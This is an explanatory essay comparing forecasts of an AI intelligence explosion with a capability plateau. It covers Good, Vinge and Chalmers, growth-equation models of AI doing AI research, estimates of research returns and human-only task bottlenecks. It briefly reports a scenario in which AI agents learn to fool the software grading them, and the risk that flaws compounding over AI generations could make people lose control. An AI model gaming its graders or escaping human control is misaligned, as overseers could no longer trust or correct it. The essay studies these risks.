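# Will Advanced AI Lead to a Sudden Singularity or to a Plateau of Widely Used Information Filters?

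## What the two predictions say

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI-driven change becomes so fast that people can no longer use earlier trends to predict what follows. Most people who expect one think it will be caused by an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each improved system is better at making further improvements. A rival prediction is that the capability of the best systems will reach a lasting plateau while their use continues to spread. AI would then become an information-filtering system, which takes in more material than anyone can attend to and passes on a smaller, selected or summarised part. Both ideas existed decades before chatbots brought them into public debate.

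### The case for an explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000, which did not happen. He also thought it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is roughly how engineers build AI today.

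The philosopher David Chalmers later identified the key step in the argument for an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) called it the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false if intelligence has a ceiling, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. Chalmers illustrates diminishing returns with a 10% gain in intelligence that leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each generation would improve on the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21%, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

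Some critics object that intelligence is not a single measurable thing, so it cannot explode. Chalmers answers this well by pointing out that the argument works with any ability that helps to produce more of itself. Programming is a candidate, since better programmers may be able to write better programming systems. Other abilities would then rise to the extent that they correlate with programming skill, which has to be checked case by case.

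A second mechanism often appears alongside Good's. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and AI systems running on the newest computers do that work, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. Chalmers traces this "speed explosion" to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. He accepts that physics rules out infinite speed, but sees little reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit.

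Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) compares the coming change to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. The paper argues that machines able to run such experiments even faster would open a similar gap, and would create still more intelligent successors on a shorter timescale. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits". He expected to be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

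Vinge's paper covers more possibilities than its reputation suggests. Besides a superhuman computer, it lists three other routes to superhuman intelligence: networks of computers and their users that "wake up" together, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. It also describes a possible plateau. If the brain turned out to be vastly more powerful than the computers of the day, Vinge wrote, hardware performance might level off early in the 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further progress. People would have superb machines and would probably consider the period a golden age, but progress would have ended.

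### The case for a processor of information

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think Vinge's story has misled a generation of AI builders. They consider it a category error to treat large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. They group the models with libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people with limited minds cope with a world too complicated for any of them. These systems work through coarse-grainings, simplified representations that keep some features of a complex thing and discard the rest. A price summarizes the conditions of production, a census category summarizes a population, and a language model summarizes an enormous body of text. The model's user is therefore dealing indirectly with the people who wrote that text, even though the user seems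 to be dealing only with a machine.

The idea comes from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell was writing about "complex information processing" in 1956. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI may become as important as markets, bureaucracy and democracy, but they say the real singularity happened two centuries ago, in the Industrial Revolution. They doubt that current models or their near successors will weigh political trade-offs better than human institutions do. They do not say when or at what level capability will stop rising, and they think the consequences of AI are impossible to predict.

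*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a "Plateau" scenario in which a shortage of data limits progress, AI agents learn to fool the software that grades them, and the technology settles into useful but narrow applications. In the scenario, these problems are already visible by 2026. Models kept improving through that year, so the timing was wrong, but a later plateau remains possible.

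### How developers build a language model

Both camps are arguing about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, which is made of many layers of simple connected units, with an adjustable strength, or weight, on each connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides building such a model into stages.

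In pre-training, the first stage, developers train the network to predict what comes next in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make similar errors less likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting network can plausibly continue almost any passage, but it is not yet a good assistant.

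Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences and sometimes depends on a program that checks the result, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this second method with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. Salvaggio, who is sceptical of an explosion, adds that skill at tasks a computer can mark does not imply the other skills that self-improvement would need, such as recognising that a line of research has failed. The warning is fair, but how far developers can extend automatic marking remains an open question. This kind of training also teaches models to write out intermediate steps before answering, so they do better with more computing time.

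Developers turn the model into an agent by adding ordinary software that gives it tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer for running code. The model plans a step, carries it out and uses the result to plan the next. It can work this way for hours after a person sets the goal.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. For now, this would look like a software company staffed entirely by AI agents, which would write the training code, run the experiments, prepare the data and start the next training run. A model would not rewrite itself while running, because frontier models are so expensive to train that developers update them only at intervals.

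That next model can be better because of more compute or better software. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models, run them or experiment on them. Better software raises algorithmic efficiency, the performance that a fixed amount of compute yields. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, though the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. Multiplied together, these rates make a year's progress equivalent to using about 15 times as much compute in a training run, or between 10 and 30 times given the uncertainty about software.

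Software can improve faster than hardware. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, and by 2030 the largest training runs may need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity, enough for millions of homes. Once someone has found and tested a better algorithm, a company can use it in every data centre it owns without waiting for a new factory. People who expect a very sudden takeoff therefore usually have in mind a software intelligence explosion, in which software improves rapidly while the stock of hardware and the number of human researchers stay the same. Whether software could keep improving that quickly depends on the returns to research effort, roughly how much extra efficiency each further doubling of research produces.

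### Two questions that the contrast runs together

"Singularity or information filter?" combines two questions, and an answer to one does not settle the other.

For the *International AI Safety Report*, the OECD drew up four paths for AI progress to 2030, each with a precedent. Progress could stall, as the speed of passenger aircraft did at about 500 knots after 1960. It could slow down, as the discovery of antibiotics did after its golden era. It could continue, as Moore's law did for five decades, with the computing power of chips doubling about every two years. Or it could accelerate, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020. The OECD judged all four plausible. Far more people flew after aircraft stopped getting faster, so a plateau in capability can still come with much wider use.

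The other question is whether the systems are independent agents that pursue goals with little supervision or tools used within a network of people and institutions. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, treats such matters separately from the rate of progress. In two of its scenarios, progress continues. People remain involved in most tasks in "Augmented Growth", while AI pushes them out of most tasks in "Transformation Economy". In two others, progress slows. "Slow Burn" brings little disruption, while "Open Frontier" brings wide adoption and considerable job losses. Knowing the rate of progress would therefore still leave much undecided about AI's effects.

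Vinge's waking network belongs in the same grid, and so does a scenario in which AI progress stalls. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic imagine that capability stays at today's level while each employee of a firm sits on top of a "pyramid of agents".

| Capability | Independent agents | Tools in a human network |
|---|---|---|
| Explodes | Good's ultraintelligent machine, designing its successors | Vinge's network of computers and users that becomes superhuman as a whole |
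| Continues steadily | "Transformation Economy" (Government Office for Science) | "Augmented Growth" (Government Office for Science) |
| Levels off | Today's agents at work in large numbers (Favaro and Clark) | "Plateau" (Centre for Future Generations) |

The columns are matters of degree. The agents in the bottom row still answer to an employee, and Vinge's network might stop looking like a tool once it woke up. The grid still shows where an argument falls short. Someone could accept Farrell and Shalizi's whole case for the right-hand column and still expect capability to climb for decades. Likewise, a steep rise in test scores is evidence about the rows but little evidence about whether the systems will act for themselves. The two questions are connected in one way, because Good's loop runs at machine speed only if machines can do the whole job of designing their successors. If people still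 do some essential part, their pace limits the loop.

### Anthropic's three futures

Favaro and Clark build their three futures around that point. In the first, the trend stalls while today's capabilities spread widely. The exponential curves of recent years may prove to be S-curves, which look exponential at first and then flatten. More compute and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would depend on a new idea. Chips and electricity may also run short. Favaro and Clark still expect large changes in this future, where a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000.

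They include this future "for completeness" but think it unlikely, because every capability they can measure, even loosely defined ones such as code quality, has followed the same upward curve. "We have not yet seen that curve bend," they write. This is decent evidence that no plateau had begun by mid-2026, but weaker evidence about 2028, because by their own account an S-curve looks like an exponential until it bends.

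They also write for Anthropic, which is not a neutral judge of how likely AI progress is to stall. The company sells the models in question, and in November 2026, five months after the essay, it sold the public shares whose value depends heavily on whether those models keep improving. The essay does argue that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, so it is not just a sales pitch, but much of its evidence comes from inside the company.

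In the second future, AI does most of the work of developing AI and efficiency gains compound, but people still choose the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Favaro and Clark think this is probably where things are heading. They report that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because its engineers now produce so much code with AI.

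In the third future, full recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their successors at a pace set by available compute and the discovery of more efficient algorithms, while people move mostly to oversight and checking. Favaro and Clark are least certain about safety in this future. Capable models might work out how to keep their successors aligned with human aims, or small flaws might compound over generations until people lose control. Even this future would not transform daily life at once. They point out that however intelligent AI becomes, learning what a drug does over decades of use still takes decades, and elections still happen on the dates a constitution sets.

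## How AI research done by AI could make progress run away

Once AI systems can do AI research, better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, or more capable ones, and these can improve the software again. Discoveries in other fields do not usually produce more researchers. A better variety of wheat, for example, feeds more people but does not turn them into plant breeders. Research also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas, so whether progress runs away depends on whether research capacity grows faster than the difficulty of finding new improvements.

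### Once round the loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one leading company could run if AI systems could do all of its research tasks as well as the best people. Its co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has enough compute for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens to do work that would take a person an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no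 more compute than today's systems do, and that none of the compute would be used to serve customers.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to show what such a workforce might do. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AI researchers. In one version of the model, the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the one after that takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

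In the other version, the second doubling needs only three papers and the third needs four and a half. The doublings then last 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to eight months. Research gets harder in both versions. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it needs more.

Good's claim that his ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion was too strong, for the reason shown by the toy model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism, arguing that machines could do all the research and still fail to set off an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

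### The growth equation

Most recent models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

- A is the quality of the software, which researchers usually measure by its algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- R is the amount of research effort at a given moment.
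- λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".
- β (beta) describes how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0, a given effort always brings the same percentage improvement. If β is above 0, the percentage shrinks as A rises, because people find the easier ideas first.
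- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, R stays the same, so this rate falls as A rises whenever β is above 0. Keeping the rate steady then requires more and more researchers.

If AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so R is proportional to A. The growth rate is then a constant times A^(λ − β). It rises with A if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

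This ratio is the "returns to research effort". The case λ = 1 shows why. The equation then implies that A^β grows linearly with the total research ever done on the software. Over the long run, doubling that total doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times, or r times.

When λ = 1, β is 1/r, and each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

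| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 27 years | No finite total |
| 1 | The same | 5 years | No finite total |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.1 years | 9.2 times the first doubling, or 4.6 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.7 years | 3.4 times the first doubling, or 1.7 years |

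At r = 2, all the doublings after the tenth would take less than three weeks in total. At r = 1.2, progress would also speed up without limit, but for the first year or two it would be hard to distinguish from steady exponential growth.

In the top row, where r is 0.7, progress keeps slowing down but never stops, so this is not a plateau. A eventually grows roughly as time to the power 2.3. Chalmers's series of shrinking gains approaches a ceiling, but this equation has no ceiling. Progress could also be fast while it was slowing down. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year. They estimate, very roughly, that this is comparable to a year of recent progress from software and hardware together.

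The condition that r be above 1 applies only to full automation. People still do an essential part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

### Why no real process reaches infinity

An infinite number of doublings in 1.7 years is a sign that the equation has stopped describing anything real. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that he is not sure anyone in the field expects AI capability to become infinite. People who use these models think the equation might fit well for a while, perhaps across a very large range of capability, before other factors become more important.

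One limit on runaway progress is a ceiling on how capable AI can become. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world. Well before AI reasons perfectly, it might reach the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow. Ord points out that discussions of an intelligence explosion often assume it would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, although it might end far below them.

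Ord's more original argument is about how long one turn of the loop takes, which he calls the generation time. In the growth equation, improvement is continuous, so every small gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a person or an AI has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute. If a turn always takes at least a month, for example, only a finite number of turns can happen before any given date. Each turn adds a finite amount, so capability at that date is still finite, however large the steps become.

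Progress could reach infinity in a finite time only if the turns shortened quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. If the first turn took half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, they would all fit into one year. If the turns took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length would grow without limit. Solomonoff's speed explosion meets this condition only because faster computers shorten the whole cycle. Ord proves that the size of each improvement hardly matters here. Adding the same small amount on every turn would be enough if the turns shortened fast enough, but even enormous improvements would not make up for turns that shortened too slowly.

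He thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink towards zero. Some loops are very short. For example, an AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that improves only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop helping. Better pre-training methods take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades.

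This allows growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord gives the example of a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would remain finite at every date. Someone relying on the standard equation would wrongly predict a singularity at some finite date, because in that equation all growth faster than exponential leads to one.

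Ord sketches a likely course for an explosion under these limits. AI first improves at the exponential rate that human researchers can manage. As machines take over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds cannot get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally it nears a ceiling and levels off. The explosion and the plateau are then two parts of one curve, and the important questions are how high it rises before it flattens and how long that takes.

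Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. This is a more practical meaning for "sudden", which cannot sensibly mean infinite. Such an explosion can happen without a mathematical singularity. As Ord notes, if AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, the world would get a decade's worth of progress every year. An explosion could even happen, briefly, with r below 1. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which r is 0.9 but the first doubling takes only three days. The first year would bring about five years' worth of progress at today's rate, the second about one and a half, and the third about one.

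The choice of measure can also produce a singularity that means very little. AI evaluators often use the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord observes that this number could go to infinity if a system stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. The system might still be poor at learning from experience or generating new ideas.

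### How researchers estimate r

Researchers estimate r from how fast some kind of software has improved and how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If both rates have been steady, r is the first divided by the second.

Chess has some of the best records. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They traced how much less computing it needed over time to play at a given strength, including a sudden drop in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. Their central estimate of r is 0.83, which would mean that a chess program that did all its own development would improve more and more slowly.

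Chess programs are only distantly related to language models, so later work looked at AI more directly. In a November 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill compared gains in training efficiency with the number of papers published in each field, and got central estimates above 1 for computer vision and language models. Eth and Davidson had already collected earlier estimates from Epoch AI, which ranged from 0.8 for chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They argued that r for AI as a whole should be higher than the efficiency figures suggest, because those figures leave out improvements made after pre-training and some gains in capability. They thought each omission might justify doubling the estimate. Their range of 1 to 4 depends heavily on that informed guess.

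Most estimates of r use the compute needed to train a model, but the compute needed to run one matters most for the loop, because it limits how many AI researchers a company can run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tried to account for this by combining one estimate of running efficiency with three of training efficiency, then dividing the result by the growth of research staff at leading AI companies. This gave an r of 1.07. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, r was above 1 in 56% of cases.

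| Source | Software | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI as a whole | None given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | AI models, mainly the cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The ranges are of different kinds. Ho and Whitfill give 90% intervals, Tadepalli gives a 95% interval and also calculated the one for chess, and Eth and Davidson's range is their best guess. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and that estimate depends heavily on how research input is measured. When Ho and Whitfill replaced the number of papers with figures for OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025, the inputs implied an r of about 0.96, roughly half the original estimate.

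Nobody knows whose work to count as research effort. A count of papers on language models leaves out research on computer vision, yet the transformer, the design behind modern language models, relies on residual connections, a technique that owes a great deal to vision research. Counting all vision papers would be no better, since most have nothing to do with language. The problem is even more basic in many fields, where Erdil and colleagues found that no available measure of research effort made the equation fit the record significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect.

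The measures of progress have similar problems. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume steady progress. The records also come from a period when compute was growing rapidly, and Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent gains from better software may have depended on that growth. The transformer, for instance, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, r could therefore be lower than estimated. Ho and Whitfill calculate that one plausible way of accounting for the compute that experiments need would divide all their estimates of r by three, bringing them below 1.

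The step from A to R has another weakness. The standard model assumes that many mediocre researchers can substitute for one excellent researcher. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. The loop could be weaker than the standard model implies if more copies of a mediocre system add little, or stronger if a slightly better system can do research that no number of weaker ones could manage.

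### Ten times faster within a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's numbers to calculate how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged over computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. The growth rate increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings of A.

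Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software alone takes to double training efficiency. Nine doublings, each taking 76% as long as the one before, would then take about 17 months. At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. They say this holds only if r stays as high as it is in the data and nothing else slows progress.

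The result depends heavily on the inputs. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than twice as fast, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. They hope the ratio r is more reliable than its two parts. If λ is instead 1 and r stays at about 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes around 23 months, which is still very fast.

Lowering r makes much more difference. With Tadepalli's central value of 1.07 and λ = 1, the same calculation gives seven and a half years and about 51 doublings. That many doublings would make the software some two quadrillion times more efficient than at the start, and it would almost certainly hit a ceiling long before then. An r slightly above 1 therefore meets the formal condition for an explosion, but doesn't produce what most people would call a sudden one.

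However, 4.5 months may be too long. That figure is based on progress with today's mostly human researchers, and a company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers might progress much faster from the start. Eth and Davidson suggest that the first doubling would take a month or two, though they describe this as speculation.

### How far the evidence stretches

Philosophers debated this issue before anyone tried to measure r. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in design ability, he wrote, seemed to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), described the speed of improvement as the design effort put into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. He argued that resistance might be low around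 the human level. A single missing insight might be holding AI back, there might already be plenty of hardware to run better software, and a machine that learned to read well could quickly absorb much of what people have written.

The best-known evidence against runaway progress comes from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found that research had become less productive in many fields, including agriculture and medicine. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

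This is strong evidence that β is above 0, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Computer chips, for example, became much harder to improve but still improved enormously. Eth and Davidson cite estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research brought five to seven doublings in computing power per dollar, though they add that these estimates may be too high. The spending covered equipment as well as researchers, so the figure is not directly comparable with r for software. Still, it shows that ideas can get much harder to find in a field where the returns to research are well above 1.

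François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a broader objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that no human brain has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself. Civilisation produces new technology because many people build on one another's work over generations, and he argued that a single clever machine could no more do this alone than a single clever person could. He also argued that science already improves itself, because its discoveries give scientists better tools. Yet science seems to advance at a roughly steady pace, even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially.

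The point about lone geniuses is persuasive against some older stories in which one machine rewrites itself. It is less persuasive against the loop that Chan and colleagues describe, in which millions of AI researchers share their results. The comparison with science is better, but scientific discoveries have affected the number of scientists only slowly and indirectly, whereas under full automation, better AI software would immediately increase the supply of AI researchers.

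A steady pace is also hard to define. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for chess players. Because the scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially.

David Thorstad's objection, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), is harder to answer. He argues that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on local evidence. The comparison with Turing covers only the range of human ability, and Bostrom's sources of easy progress are mostly gains that a system could make once. We can't infer from either whether the tenth or fiftieth generation of AI could still easily improve on the last. Thorstad thinks a claim as dramatic as the singularity needs much better support.

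Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the growth equation, measurements over a limited range cannot establish that a process will run away to infinity, because high returns could later fall. Low returns could also later rise, so such measurements cannot confidently rule out an explosion either. A measured value of r is therefore limited evidence for an explosion if it is above 1 and limited evidence against one if it is below 1.

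Thorstad's objection is a very good reason to doubt forecasts that need 50 doublings of software efficiency, but it matters less for smaller explosions. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe needs about 8.5 doublings, which would make software roughly 360 times more efficient. AI software has already improved by more than that. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But those years also brought far more compute and many more human researchers, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without an increase in either.

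## What could hold the loop back: human-only tasks, compute, data and time

The growth equation describes research that AI does entirely by itself and that needs only more AI labour to go faster. Real AI research also uses people, chips for experiments, training data and time. A software intelligence explosion would multiply the AI labour but leave these other inputs roughly unchanged. The outcome therefore depends on how far AI labour can substitute for them.

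### When one input can replace another

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If butter becomes 1% more expensive relative to margarine and a bakery responds by using 2% less butter per kilogram of margarine, its elasticity of substitution between the two is 2. A delivery firm needs one driver for every van, whatever either costs, so its elasticity is 0.

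If one input becomes free and unlimited while the other stays fixed, the effect on output depends on whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is above 1, output can grow without limit, as when the bakery carries on with margarine alone. Below 1, output reaches a ceiling. The delivery firm is the extreme case, because ten drivers with a thousand free vans can still drive only ten of them. At exactly 1 there is no ceiling, but output grows more slowly than the plentiful input. Many arguments about bottlenecks in AI research depend on which side of 1 σ is on.

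### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli's estimate of r, 1.07, comes from a model in which AI automates part of AI research. The research consists of many tasks, such as writing code, finding bugs and choosing which idea to test. AI can do a share of them, α (alpha), which Tadepalli calls its capability, and a fixed number of human researchers, L, do the rest. Efficiency is the amount of work a unit of compute yields on the tasks AI can already do. Getting better at one of those tasks counts as a gain in efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that doing a task superbly is worth the same as doing it adequately with less compute.

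Suppose efficiency improved so much that AI labour became unlimited. The human researchers would leave every automated task and concentrate on the share that remained, 1 − α. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, each remaining task would get ten times as much human work as before. With σ at 0, research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, so it could go ten times as fast and no faster. With a higher σ, a glut of automated work partly makes up for the shortage of human work, so the limit is higher. The general formula is:

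maximum research capacity = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, which makes the exponent −1/0.39, or about −2.56. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, research capacity can rise at most about 366-fold (10 to the power 2.56).

| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum increase as σ approaches 0 | Maximum increase if σ = 0.61 | Maximum increase if σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 5.9-fold | 59-fold |
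| 90% | 10-fold | 366-fold | About 760,000-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | About 134,000-fold | About 580 billion-fold |

The last column uses the top of Tadepalli's range for σ. Its larger figures are too big to take literally, but they show how much the ceiling depends on a number that nobody has measured. Tadepalli took 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation. Such models draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy, and those estimates may be a poor guide to AI research.

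Research capacity also approaches the ceiling slowly. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is 0.61, the model gives a 68-fold increase over people working alone when there is 100 times as much AI labour as human labour, and about a 207-fold increase when there is 1,000 times as much.

Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient would not be enough either. Research capacity in the model can never exceed the total supply of human and AI labour, and only greater efficiency adds to the number of AI researchers. If a company employs 1,000 researchers and has chips that can do the work of another 1,000, it could at most double what its people could do alone, even if its AI learned every remaining task. It would be spreading the same AI labour over more tasks.

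An explosion in this model therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both efficiency and the ceiling set by human-only tasks. Tadepalli calls the number of times efficiency doubles the "efficiency returns" and the number of times the ceiling doubles the "capability returns". Both must be above 1, and in the long run the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up. AI never takes over the last human task in this model, but an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough. The model therefore does not need to assume full automation, as most earlier ones did.

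The r of 1.07 mentioned earlier measures how much research improves AI efficiency. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 that the loop must exceed to keep accelerating.

The capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli combined the growth of AI time horizons with data on how long tasks take people. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. Tadepalli then removed the part of the growth that came from more training compute and estimated capability returns at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. If that is right, human-only tasks are much less of an obstacle than slow progress in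 efficiency.

Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times to see how the uncertainties combine. The capability returns were above 1 in 85% of the draws, and both returns were above 1 in 49%. The 49% depends on the ranges, which came from a judgement about which published estimates to cover, and Tadepalli denies that it is the probability of an explosion. Even for someone who accepts the model, the data on past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability.

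The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning all the other inputs exactly would remove only 24% of it. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli blends four estimates of that rate, which disagree widely. Half the weight goes to work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues on the price of running open-weight models, which anyone can download. They found that, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. That estimate alone would give efficiency returns of about 1.36.

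A different study led by Gundlach gives the lowest estimate. The researchers retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and attributed most of the gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes that help much more at large scale. Everything else improved efficiency only 2.6-fold over the whole period, which would imply efficiency returns of about 0.1. For a software explosion, the right figure is probably between the two. A company that already owns huge clusters of chips would get the full benefit of a new algorithm that works best at scale, but it would lose the extra benefit that came from enlarging the clusters every year.

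The capability estimate of 3.45 is less certain than its precision suggests. The 60% figure comes from 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Tadepalli is therefore extrapolating from a few days' work at most to projects that last months. If the calculation used all the tasks longer than one hour, the capability returns would fall to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 would have a similar effect. With both changes, the returns would be about 0.5, and human-only tasks would prevent an explosion.

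The length of a task may also be the wrong measure of whether it will stay human. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI agents might lack research taste, or judgement about what is worth trying, and a person can make such a choice in five minutes. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They add that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

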